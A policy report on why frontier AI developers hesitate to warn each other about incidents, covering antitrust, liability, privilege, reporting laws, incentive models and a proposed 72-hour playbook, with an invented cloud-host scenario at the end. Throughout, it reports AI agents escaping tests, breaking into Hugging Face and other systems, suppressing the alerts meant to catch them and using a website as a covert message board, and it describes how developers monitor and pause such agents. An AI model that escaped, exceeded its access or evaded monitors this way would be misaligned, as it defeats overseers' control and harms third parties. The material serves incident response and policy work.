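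The Justice Department could also issue a business review letter on a particular plan, as it did during the pandemic for several joint efforts to supply protective equipment and medicine. ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition policy, suggests such a letter for AI companies, limited to security risks and on the condition that the group's best practices not become a barrier to newcomers.

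Private plaintiffs could still sue, and state officials could take a different view. *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*, from the law firm Wiley, advises companies to watch the states as well as the federal guidelines, because several state attorneys general are focusing on information sharing between competitors.

Without guidance, statements from the Justice Department may make lawyers more cautious. In April 2026, Assefi, the department's antitrust chief, said officials talked "every single day" about companies breaking the law on information-sharing and collaboration. According to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, Assefi would not discuss OpenAI, Google and Anthropic's work on distillation, except to say that the department monitored it.

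A Just Security article supports guidance as a first step but not as a substitute for the bill. Companies remained so uncertain after the 2014 statement that Congress passed the 2015 Act 20 months later. The article argues that AI is moving too fast for a similar delay.

### The dispute over an exemption

In September 2026, after several AI companies' leaders called for slower development, the debate turned to a much broader exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for protection that would let them coordinate a slowdown. In business, a moat is an advantage that keeps competitors out.

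The charge is serious because the companies asking for protection are the ones leading the race. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Anthropic's chief executive that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf mainly asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all.

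An agreement among the leading companies to slow down would, by itself, help a start-up that kept going. An agreement on who gets access to new models would be a greater threat to newcomers. Just Security gives such an agreement as one use for the bill. If several companies first released their most capable models only to trusted partners, Chinese labs would have to wait longer to distil them, but an American start-up that was not a trusted partner would also have to wait.

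The bill's supporters reply that its protections would be available to small developers as well as to members of the Frontier Model Forum. They also expect the burden of proof, the notice to the Justice Department and the threat of an injunction to deter abuse. These safeguards would help more against a secret or dishonest agreement than against an open one that three large companies made in good faith but that shut out their smaller rivals.

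FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has good reason to be suspicious of AI companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption. Together, the two could harm competition more than either would alone, because regulation can make it expensive to enter a market while an exemption lets the companies already there stop competing. The sponsors can answer that their bill contains no new regulation of AI and leaves price-fixing and monopolisation illegal. But the FTC would not receive the notices, so it would have less chance to spot an abuse early.

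Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the campaign for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". They accept some contact between the companies and suggest a way to structure safety talks without an exemption. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began working together on safety without one, which supports Hanley and Rao's argument. If the companies can already do what safety requires, they may want the exemption for another purpose.

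Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill, gives the best reply. Once companies can share information about threats without legal risk, Gandhi says, "they lose the excuse for staying silent". If antitrust is only a pretext, the bill would remove it. Just Security concedes that the 2015 Act may not have changed much about what was legal, but argues that it made the law far clearer. Clarity matters because a company can be sued even if its conduct is legal. In the class action over the alleged slowdown pact, the plaintiffs claim that slower development could harm paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The bill's defence for joint delays would help those companies only if they had notified the Justice Department before they began.

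Antitrust experts on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel raised more general objections. One warned that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another worried that Congress would write rules that new technology soon made obsolete. Most of the panel preferred guidance, although one expert doubted that today's agencies would do it well. The supporters' point about private lawsuits does not address the worry about obsolete rules, and a fixed list of six risks could easily miss a new kind of incident.

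The bill has fairly broad support outside the industry. Its 14 named endorsers include AI safety groups, conservative think tanks and the health sector's threat-sharing center. Google is the only frontier developer among them. OpenAI and Anthropic may support the bill without being listed, but the endorsements are not evidence that the largest labs are driving it.

### Which objections apply to emergencies

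Most of the dispute concerns long slowdowns. An agreement to hold back models for a year could reduce competition and would give the companies much power over the technology. Sending a competitor a host name during an incident does neither. Karpf's question about self-regulation and Ferguson's suspicion of regulation combined with an exemption have little to do with such a message, and the question put to the Chamber's panel did not cover one.

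The claim that no exemption is needed applies most to emergency sharing. Existing law already permits most warnings, so the bill would mainly reassure lawyers. Good guidance might provide much of that reassurance sooner, and renewing the 2015 Act would cover many of the same incidents.

The moat objection also applies to emergencies in one respect, because the bill would let companies choose whom to warn. If the six members of the Forum warned only each other, a start-up with the same flaw would remain exposed and might lose customers to the companies that had fixed it. Intel and the other chipmakers made a similar choice over Spectre and Meltdown. Congress could reduce this problem by protecting only warnings that companies offer to every developer they believe is affected, except suspected attackers.

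Emergency halts involve both disputes, because a halt that starts as a response to an incident can turn into a slowdown. OpenAI's autumn training pause lasted almost four weeks. If several companies had paused together, outsiders would have struggled to tell when the emergency ended. Congress could, for example, protect a joint halt for seven days after notice and require the Justice Department's approval for anything longer. That would give companies time to investigate without settling whether they should be allowed to slow AI development together.

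## Other reasons a company may hold back: liability, reporting duties and commercial advantage

An antitrust exemption would remove only one of a company's reasons to stay silent. A developer that warns a rival about its own failure creates a record of what went wrong while people harmed by the failure may be deciding whether to sue. The warning could also reveal customers' data or trade secrets, trigger a deadline for reporting to a regulator, or help a competitor avoid an incident that would have lost it customers.

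### Warnings as evidence

In American courts, plaintiffs can usually use a company's own statements against it. Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence exempts such statements from the ban on hearsay, and California has a similar rule. An engineer's email to a competitor generally counts as the company's statement if the engineer sent it as part of their job.

OpenAI already faces lawsuits in which an early warning could have become evidence. On 29 September 2026, a public interest group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued over the Hugging Face break-in. The group alleges that OpenAI employees or officers caused the unauthorised access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). If OpenAI had told other developers on 5 July that its agents had taken over an internal server,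 the group could now cite that warning to argue that OpenAI knew of the danger six days before the first theft of secrets. OpenAI could not escape liability by arguing that the agents acted on their own, because California ruled out that defence in 2025.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies partly on OpenAI's admission that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also describes what OpenAI produced under subpoena, including redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about security incidents. If a company warns a rival in confidence, a state may therefore one day read the warning. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state even uses safety findings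 OpenAI chose to publish, including that its agents could suppress the alerts meant to catch them.

OpenAI's spokesperson complained that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major lab has identified. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) had predicted in July that companies that volunteered information would attract more scrutiny than those that did not. But a company that hid an incident might face a worse complaint than one that admitted it, since Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and obstructing the investigation.

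The existing protections are narrow. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 stops plaintiffs from using later safety measures, such as new limits on testing, to prove negligence, but it generally doesn't cover a description of what went wrong. The 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act bars lawsuits over sharing a cyber threat indicator, but not over the break-in that the indicator came from. Under the Act, receiving an indicator creates no duty to act on it, which helps a competitor that gets a warning and cannot respond in time.

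An early warning may also contain mistakes. California's frontier AI law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

### Legal privilege

Companies often have lawyers direct the investigation of an incident so that the findings stay confidential. Attorney–client privilege protects communications made to get legal advice, but a company usually loses the privilege if it shows those communications to an outsider. The work-product doctrine protects material prepared because of expected litigation. This protection is harder to lose, because sharing the material generally ends it only if the material reaches an adversary or becomes much more likely to.

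Companies can share privileged advice if they have a common legal interest and agree to keep it confidential. But in *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), the federal appeals court that covers California held that wanting the same outcome is not enough. Two developers that expect lawsuits over the same flaw might qualify, while two that only want to stop an attacker might not. The 2015 Act preserves privilege when a company gives an indicator to the federal government, but has no equivalent rule for giving one to a competitor.

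Privilege is a poor reason to withhold a host name. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court said that privilege covers communications with lawyers, not the underlying facts. Forwarding the investigators' report is much riskier. In litigation over a data breach at the bank Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank in 2020 to hand over a consultant's report, mainly because the bank would have commissioned a similar one for business reasons anyway. The bank had given the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. An AI company would do better to write a separate technical note for its peers and leave the legal analysis with its lawyers.

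### Customer data

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what communication and computing services may disclose about their customers. A provider can generally give another company account records, such as a name or an internet address, but not the content of messages. One exception allows disclosures necessary to protect the provider's own rights or property. How fully the Act applies to chatbots is unsettled, so a cautious lawyer would treat a customer's prompts as protected content.

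The 2015 Act overrides such restrictions for cyber threat indicators. Before sharing one, a company must remove any personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. An engineer could extract an attacker's malicious code and host names from a conversation in a few minutes. Sending the whole conversation would be faster but harder to defend, especially if the attacker had pasted in stolen data about other people.

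In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation covers internet addresses that can identify a person. It treats network security as a legitimate reason to process personal data if the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. Companies should therefore be able to share a short list of suspect accounts, but the sender needs reasonable evidence for each one, since an innocent customer on the list could lose access to several AI services at once.

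### Trade secrets and securities rules

A company keeps legal protection for a trade secret only if it takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court said that an owner loses its property right by disclosing the secret to people who have no duty to keep it confidential. Companies can avoid this by signing a confidentiality agreement before any incident, as the Frontier Model Forum's members have done. But a rival's engineers will still remember what they learned, and AI developers guard some of this information closely. In December 2025, xAI sued California over a law that requires developers to describe their training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

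A company can warn others about a package server without revealing secrets, but it is harder to explain a jailbreak without explaining the safeguard it defeats.

Publicly traded companies, such as Microsoft and Meta, must also consider securities law. Under a 2023 SEC rule, they have four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after deciding it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would care about it. The US Attorney General can delay the disclosure if it would endanger national security or public safety. Regulation FD forbids these companies from giving material information to selected investors and market professionals before making it public.

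Neither rule prevents a private warning, as Erik Gerding, then a senior SEC official, explained in a 2024 statement on selective disclosure of cybersecurity incidents. Regulation FD does not normally cover disclosures to a competitor's security team, and a confidentiality agreement removes most of the remaining doubt. Recipients must not trade on the warning. The sender must also describe the incident consistently, because it will struggle to convince the SEC that an incident was immaterial after telling rivals it was grave.

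### Three reporting clocks

A company deciding whether to warn its rivals may also have to report the incident to several governments. These duties are new. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What peer companies get |
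|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | A state summary report from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe one has occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | An anonymised annual summary from 2028 |
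| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A serious incident | Act: "without undue delay"; code: 2 to 15 days | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Nothing required |

Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer must then tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

California and New York define a critical safety incident identically, and so does a similar law in Illinois. It can be any of the following:

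- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The underlying risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

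Only the last could fit the Hugging Face break-in. Arnold and Llerena doubt that it does, mainly because the damage was far from catastrophic. They also point out that it is circular to require a company to establish deception and increased risk before it reports, since reports are meant to help establish such things.

The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but OpenAI has signed it. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the code's deadlines for a first report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The reporting company then sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which grades AI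 companies on safety, found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. In September 2026, OpenAI announced one for misbehaving models.

None of the deadlines in these laws requires anyone to tell another developer. California may pass a report to its legislature, the governor and the federal government (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), but the public cannot get it through a records request (CalMatters, 2025). New York may share reports with other government bodies (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The EU code comes closest to a warning system, because a company's first report must include any action the company recommends to the AI Office. The company could recommend alerting other developers, but the office would not have to agree.

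OpenAI's discovery of 5 July probably did not trigger any of the three reporting duties, and the New York law was not yet in force. If all three deadlines had run from that date, reports would have been due in New York on 8 July, in the EU on 10 July and in California on 20 July. The New York and EU deadlines fall before the agents stole anything from Hugging Face, but an agency that received a report would have had no duty to warn anyone. Arnold and Llerena want governments to have the power to alert vulnerable companies.

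### Whether the July incident was reportable in the EU

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Küsters (2026), in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident: Reward Hacking Was Not the Whole Story*, thinks the incident probably fell outside the reporting rules.

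They differ partly because the Act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) noted that nobody knows how this applies to a model that escapes from a supposedly closed test. OpenAI's agents ran on an unreleased model and on GPT-5.6 Sol, which Europeans could already use. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade association, argues that OpenAI therefore had a duty to report serious incidents involving GPT-5.6 Sol. This seems the better view of the July incident. If only the unreleased model had escaped, OpenAI would have had a much stronger case for not reporting it.

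Whether the break-in was serious enough is also debatable. The Act's definition, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A cyberattack on a software company does not obviously fit that definition, although the code sets a separate deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches.

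OpenAI appears to read the reporting duty narrowly. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported in September that the company had filed no report about agents that targeted RubyGems, a software registry, in May. Independent researchers made that incident public. Euractiv also wrote that OpenAI had not reported its agents' use of a German-language website as a message board. Ten days earlier, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) had said that OpenAI did report the message board incident. Euractiv is more reliable on this point because it was in direct contact with a Commission spokesperson and its account is more recent.

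Signatories to the code recognise that reporting is "not an admission of wrongdoing". That should make companies less afraid to report to the EU, but it does not bind a court in San Francisco. Companies can also face further questions after they volunteer information. Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the office did so after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

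### How a warning could trigger a report

In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum advised policymakers to prevent voluntary sharing from creating a duty to report. It argued that companies will "rationally limit what they share" if they expect a warning to bring in a regulator.

A private warning does not start the reporting period under any of the three laws, but it can be evidence of when that period started. New York's 72 hours begin once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If a developer tells its rivals on Saturday that a model has deceived its monitors, it will have trouble arguing that it did not form that belief until the following Wednesday.

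A company that receives a warning has a similar problem. If it searches its logs and finds the same failure, it may have to report an incident of its own, which it could avoid by not looking. Anthropic searched after OpenAI's disclosure, found three break-ins, and later received questions about them from the AI Office.

The Forum's members would have to file these reports, so they have an interest in narrow rules. Their concern is still reasonable, and lawmakers could address it without narrowing the duty. For example, lawmakers could forbid regulators from using a company's prompt warning to its peers as evidence that its report was late.

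### When a company gains from warning others

Each of these risks increases what a company could lose by warning its peers, while most of the benefit goes to other companies. Let *b* be what the company gains from a warning, *c* what it loses, and *B* what everyone else gains. The company warns its peers if *b* > *c*, but society benefits from a warning whenever *b* + *B* > *c*. If *c* lies between *b* and *b* + *B*, the company stays silent although a warning would do more good than harm.

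Here is an example with invented numbers. A developer discovers that agents can escape through a flaw in a package server that three competitors also use. Each competitor has a 10% chance of a break-in costing $50 million, which a warning would prevent. The warning is therefore worth $5 million to each of them and $15 million in total. The developer would gain $1 million, because its competitors would send back useful log entries. Its costs would be:

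- $0.5 million for staff and legal review
- $2.5 million in expected liability, from a 10% chance of losing a $25 million lawsuit
- $1 million in business it would have won from a competitor that suffered a break-in

The total benefit is $16 million and the cost is $4 million, so the developer should warn the others. But it would lose $3 million by doing so. (Society's gain is even larger than the $12 million difference, because the last $1 million is not destroyed. The competitors simply keep those customers.)

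Now suppose a law gives the developer immunity for the warning, or the competitors agree to share future warnings only with companies that share theirs. Assume this reciprocity is worth $2 million to the developer.

| Arrangement | Developer's gain | Developer's cost | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 million | $4 million | Silence |
| Immunity | $1 million | $1.5 million | Silence |
| Reciprocity | $3 million | $4 million | Silence |
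| Immunity and reciprocity | $3 million | $1.5 million | Warning |

Either arrangement might be enough by itself if the numbers were different. Immunity works best when companies hold back mainly because they fear lawsuits, and it doesn't address the loss of commercial advantage.

A legal duty to warn would change the company's choice if the expected penalty for silence exceeded the $3 million that silence saves. A $10 million fine with a 40% chance of detection would be enough, since the expected penalty is $4 million. With a 20% chance of detection, the expected penalty is only $2 million. New York can fine a company at most $1 million for a first failure to report, which would be too little even if the state caught every offender.

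*The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2016) models a regulator whose auditors cannot tell a company that hid a breach from one that never noticed it. It finds that it may be hard to set penalties so that a reporting law does more good than harm. A duty to warn competitors would have the same problem, and might lead some companies to look less carefully for incidents.

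Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, showed that companies that share security information can reach the same level of security for less money. But each company is tempted to use the others' information while contributing little, so an agreement to share may fail unless something rewards contributors.

*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) presents a model in which sharing is more valuable when companies sell similar products, because better security increases demand and softens price competition. This might apply to AI developers if a break-in at one company makes customers distrust all of them. If customers move to a competitor instead, that competitor benefits from the break-in, as in the example. Both papers study routine sharing, not how executives behave on the first night of an incident.

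### Evidence from cybersecurity

The US government has already tried offering immunity. Since 2016, CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing programme has let companies and agencies exchange cyber threat indicators for free, with the legal protections of the 2015 Act. *Only 6 Non-Federal Groups Share Cyber Threat Info with Homeland Security* (Nextgov, 2018) reported that about 190 organisations outside the federal government were receiving indicators, but only six were contributing them.

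The number of participants later fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, according to *CISA Faces Challenges Sharing Cyber Threat Information* (Department of Homeland Security Office of Inspector General, 2024). The number of indicators shared fell by 93% over the same period, partly because one major contributor stopped sharing. The volume had recovered by 2024, but most of it came from a few participants.

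The model predicts this when sharing is legally protected but an organisation can receive everything and contribute nothing. There are other explanations, though. The inspector general had found in 2020 that indicators often arrived without the context needed to act on them, and some companies may have preferred to share through private groups. The figures show that legal protection was not enough, but they cannot show how much sharing there would have been without it.

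Private groups can reward contributors more easily, because members know who gives and who only takes. Mermoud and colleagues (2019), in *To Share or Not to Share*, surveyed 424 members of Switzerland's national information-sharing center, and 262 answered. Members who expected something in return tended to share more, and those who found sharing laborious tended to share less. The survey cannot prove that expecting something in return caused members to share more, but the finding is consistent with the Frontier Model Forum, whose six members exchange jailbreaks.

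Commercial rivalry can also stop companies from sharing useful information. Banks hire specialist firms to take down phishing websites, which imitate a bank to steal passwords. *The Consequence of Non-cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing* (Moore and Clayton, 2008) compared the lists of sites held by two such firms. Each firm was unaware of many sites attacking its own clients that its competitor already knew about, so those sites stayed online longer. The paper estimates that this put more than $300 million a year at risk. Each firm treated its list as a product, and an AI company might treat its knowledge of attackers the same way.

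An emergency can overcome some of this reluctance. In 2020, more than 4,000 volunteers joined the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition to share information about criminals exploiting the pandemic. *Helping Hands* (Bouwman et al., 2022) found that the coalition mostly collected information the security industry already had. Existing detection systems had already detected about 58% of the web domains on the coalition's blocklist when it listed them, but only 25% of those related to the pandemic. The volunteers contributed most when the threat was new, which is also when an AI developer's warning would be most useful to its rivals.

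## A shared playbook for the first 72 hours

A company that wants to warn its rivals needs to know whom to call outside working hours, what it may send and who can stop a test. Companies can settle these questions in advance with a shared playbook. No group of competing AI developers appears to have one for active incidents, but OpenAI has set deadlines for its own staff, Anthropic has automated part of the same work, and researchers have proposed some parts of a shared playbook.

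### OpenAI's 30-minute rules

In August 2026, OpenAI described how it now monitors its models during training and testing. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated systems, which look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. Staff then work to these deadlines:

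1. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors noticing something concerning.
2. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour.
3. If those teams cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under the third rule, staff pause by default and need a reason to continue. If the alert of 27 June had counted as severe, OpenAI's responders would have had to pause the test instead of letting it run.

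The two deadlines together allow up to an hour between the monitors detecting a problem and the pause. The agents may have been misbehaving for longer than that, since the hour starts only at detection.

The monitoring is compulsory for reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, it covers all tool use. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, and some competitors may not want to commit that much extra computing power. Forlini reports that OpenAI called the safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" but said the incident had made them more urgent.

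OpenAI had not finished its response plan when it published its technical report. It was still defining severity levels and deciding who could pause a test, notify affected parties or approve a restart. It was also building a tool to stop every test of a given type across the company, and a system to end a test if nobody responded to an on-call alert. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes fully automatic shutdown for severe problems as the eventual goal.

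The escape on 20 September shows why OpenAI might want that, since staff took far longer than 30 minutes to stop the run by hand.

### Rules at other developers

Anthropic relies more on automation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that watches for models trying to escape a test or unexpectedly reaching the internet. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. This is faster than OpenAI's rule because it doesn't wait for a person to act. However, it ends only one task, and Anthropic gives no deadline for the human's next step. The human can also misjudge the alert. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives.

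When outside firms test Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced safeguards, Anthropic also asks them to monitor each test live and end it if the model exceeds its permitted scope. These terms could protect competitors that use the same firms. Irregular was the testing firm involved in incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

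A shared tester can also hold information back out of courtesy to its clients. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the firm waited to publish its report until all the customers concerned had made statements. The firm may have warned them privately before then. A joint plan could remove this doubt by requiring a shared tester to warn all its clients at the same time.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI do not appear to have published a deadline like OpenAI's. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) notes that Google DeepMind does have alerts for models that approach dangerous capabilities. Those alerts help the company decide what safeguards a model needs, but they don't establish who should respond when an agent escapes. Mengesha argues that the leading developers' policies all concentrate on preventing failures and leave companies to improvise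 a joint response.

### What a cross-company version would need

OpenAI's rule binds only OpenAI, and competitors could not adopt it jointly without changing it. Competitors cannot examine the reasoning of OpenAI's models as OpenAI's monitors can, so a warning to them has to include something they can check, such as a host name or the name of a flawed program.

The threshold for warning others should also be higher than the threshold for pausing a test. Suppose six developers each have two severe alerts a week that turn out to be false. If they shared every alert, each developer would receive ten false warnings a week and, at three hours of searching per warning, spend 30 hours on them. Staff would soon stop treating warnings as urgent. A developer could pause its own test on suspicion, but warn others only when it has evidence that agents or attackers have left its systems, or that a flaw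 probably affects other developers.

The companies could promise to answer a warning and search their records by a set time, while each decided alone whether to stop its tests. That would avoid most of the antitrust risk of a joint halt and should also be easier to agree on. Mengesha expects companies to resist fixed triggers that limit their managers' freedom, and a promise to search records limits it much less than a promise to stop tests.

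Several parts of a joint plan already exist in some form. Mengesha proposes one of the others, and *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for deciding which incidents are serious. Parts marked "inferred" in the table are based on the delays of July 2026 or on practice in other industries, and no AI developers are known to have adopted them jointly.

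| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Staff on call at all hours | In force at OpenAI for its own alerts; inferred for calls from rivals |
| A way to verify callers | Inferred |
| Signed terms on using warnings | In force among the Frontier Model Forum's six members |
| Lawyers' advance approval for listed acts | Inferred |
| Severity levels | Proposed by Gomez and colleagues; OpenAI is writing its own |
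| Response plans on file | Proposed by Mengesha |
| Exercises | Held by government and industry; inferred for calls between rivals |
| A deadline for pausing a test | In force at OpenAI |
| A deadline for answering a rival | Inferred |
| A named person who approves restarts | Planned at OpenAI; inferred for the other companies |

Staffing a contact desk around the clock takes at least four full-time staff, because a week has 168 hours, and more to cover holidays and illness. A large developer can afford this, and its existing security team may already cover those hours. A start-up could instead give the coordinator the phone numbers of two engineers who take turns on call. Whoever answers must be able to stop a test or, within minutes, reach someone who can.

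**Verifying callers.** The companies could exchange phone numbers and encryption keys in person and check every month that they still work. A colleague's voice is no longer good evidence of who is calling, because AI can imitate it. Whoever receives a call should hang up and call back on the number in the directory.

Lawyers could approve in advance a list of actions that a duty engineer may take alone: sending host names and hashed credentials, searching logs and reporting the result, revoking the company's own credentials, and pausing its own tests. The engineer would call a lawyer before naming a customer or lending staff. Only senior executives, with a lawyer on the call, could discuss a joint halt.

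**Severity levels.** Gomez and colleagues would escalate three kinds of incident immediately, even before anyone confirms harm: a model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of model weights, and a developer losing control of a model. They would also assess together any incidents that share a cause. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June and 5 July involved the same benchmark and server, so together they would have looked more serious than either did alone.

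The researchers tried their scheme on ten cases. It escalated five, produced a lower-level alert for two and discarded three. A case of a misaligned autonomous agent reached only the lower level. The scheme is meant to identify incidents that need an international response, so competing developers would want a lower threshold for warning each other. They might use levels like these:

| Level | Example | Response |
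|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agents misbehave inside one company's test network | The company responds alone |
| 2 | Agents get out, or a flaw probably affects other developers | Desks acknowledge a warning within an hour and report their first search results within four |
| 3 | Someone steals a model's weights, or agents attack several organisations | The coordinator phones senior staff at every company, and victims tell the authorities at once |

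OpenAI's 5 July discovery would have been Level 2, because other developers could have been running the same server software. But the levels work only if staff can recognise an incident. Microsoft warns that a company whose incident categories leave out AI harms will file them under "other" and lose track of them.

Mengesha suggests that a public authority keep a registry of response plans. The authority would publish scenarios, and AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would file what they would do in each one, what would trigger those actions and what resources they would commit. The authority would then look for gaps, such as three companies that each expect another to call the victim. A company might have to post a bond, which it would lose if it didn't follow its plan.

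The registry could help companies prepare without negotiating with each other. But if competitors could read each other's plans to pause, a plaintiff might treat the registry as evidence of an agreement. Mengesha would allow restricted access to the filings, so the authority could show each company only what it needs to know.

### What exercises have found

CISA held the first AI incident exercise with AI companies in June 2024 at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. The participants included OpenAI and Nvidia, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). CISA did not disclose what incident they simulated. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* says that its two exercises were meant to find ways for companies and government to share information and work together. CISA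 used the lessons in its AI playbook, but the playbook doesn't show how well the participants did.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions that the research organisation RAND Europe ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for cyberattacks. In the second round, a competitor released an equally capable model with downloadable weights and few safeguards.

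The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they faced one. They had to rely on the developer's own account of its model's risks, and international negotiations were too slow to help. These findings support setting thresholds and opening communication channels before an incident. They don't show that a plan between companies would work, because officials played all the roles and had no competitor to call.

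Competing developers could run an exercise that begins with an unannounced call at 3 a.m. and measures how long it takes to reach someone who can stop a test. Another exercise could include a fake caller. The companies could also plant a harmless host name in their logs and check whether staff at each desk find it within four hours.

### An invented incident at a cloud host

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal and used it as a base to attack Hugging Face. Modal told OpenAI that the agents had not compromised the platform itself. In the following invented incident, a cloud host sees an attack but does not know whose agents are responsible.

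Quarry is the cloud host. Alder, Birch and Cedar are AI developers with a joint plan, and Dogwood is a start-up that has not joined it. The three developers have appointed a coordinator with staff on call. The deadlines and safeguards are inferred unless a source is named.

### Hour 0: the host sends a warning

At 10 p.m. on a Friday, Quarry notices that someone is using three customers' credentials to start hundreds of machines. The commands arrive too quickly and steadily for a person to be typing them. Quarry's duty engineer copies the logs before revoking the credentials. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, also puts preserving evidence first. But if copying would take an hour and the intruder is stealing data, Quarry should cut off access at once.

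The engineer calls the coordinator and writes a first message. The checklists in CISA's AI playbook are a good starting point, but they are for reports to the government. A message to other companies can be shorter:

| Item | What Quarry writes |
|---|---|
| What happened | An intruder used three stolen credentials to start 340 machines |
| When | Since 9:12 p.m.; still trying to log in at 10:25 p.m. |
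| How certain | The credentials are certainly stolen; AI agents are a guess |
| Indicators | Two host names, one outside storage account and hashes of the three credentials |
| Request | Search for these; acknowledge by 11 p.m. and send first results by 2 a.m. |
| Who may see it | Colleagues who need to know (AMBER+STRICT under the Traffic Light Protocol) |
| Contact | Quarry's duty desk; next update at midnight |

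Quarry leaves out the customers' names and any speculation about which developer is responsible.

It could be a false alarm, such as a security test that the customers ordered themselves. Quarry phones the customers and checks its list of authorised tests. If it cannot rule out an attack within 30 minutes, it sends the warning, marked as provisional. If the warning turned out to be wrong, the developers would lose a few hours searching, and Quarry could withdraw it without a penalty.

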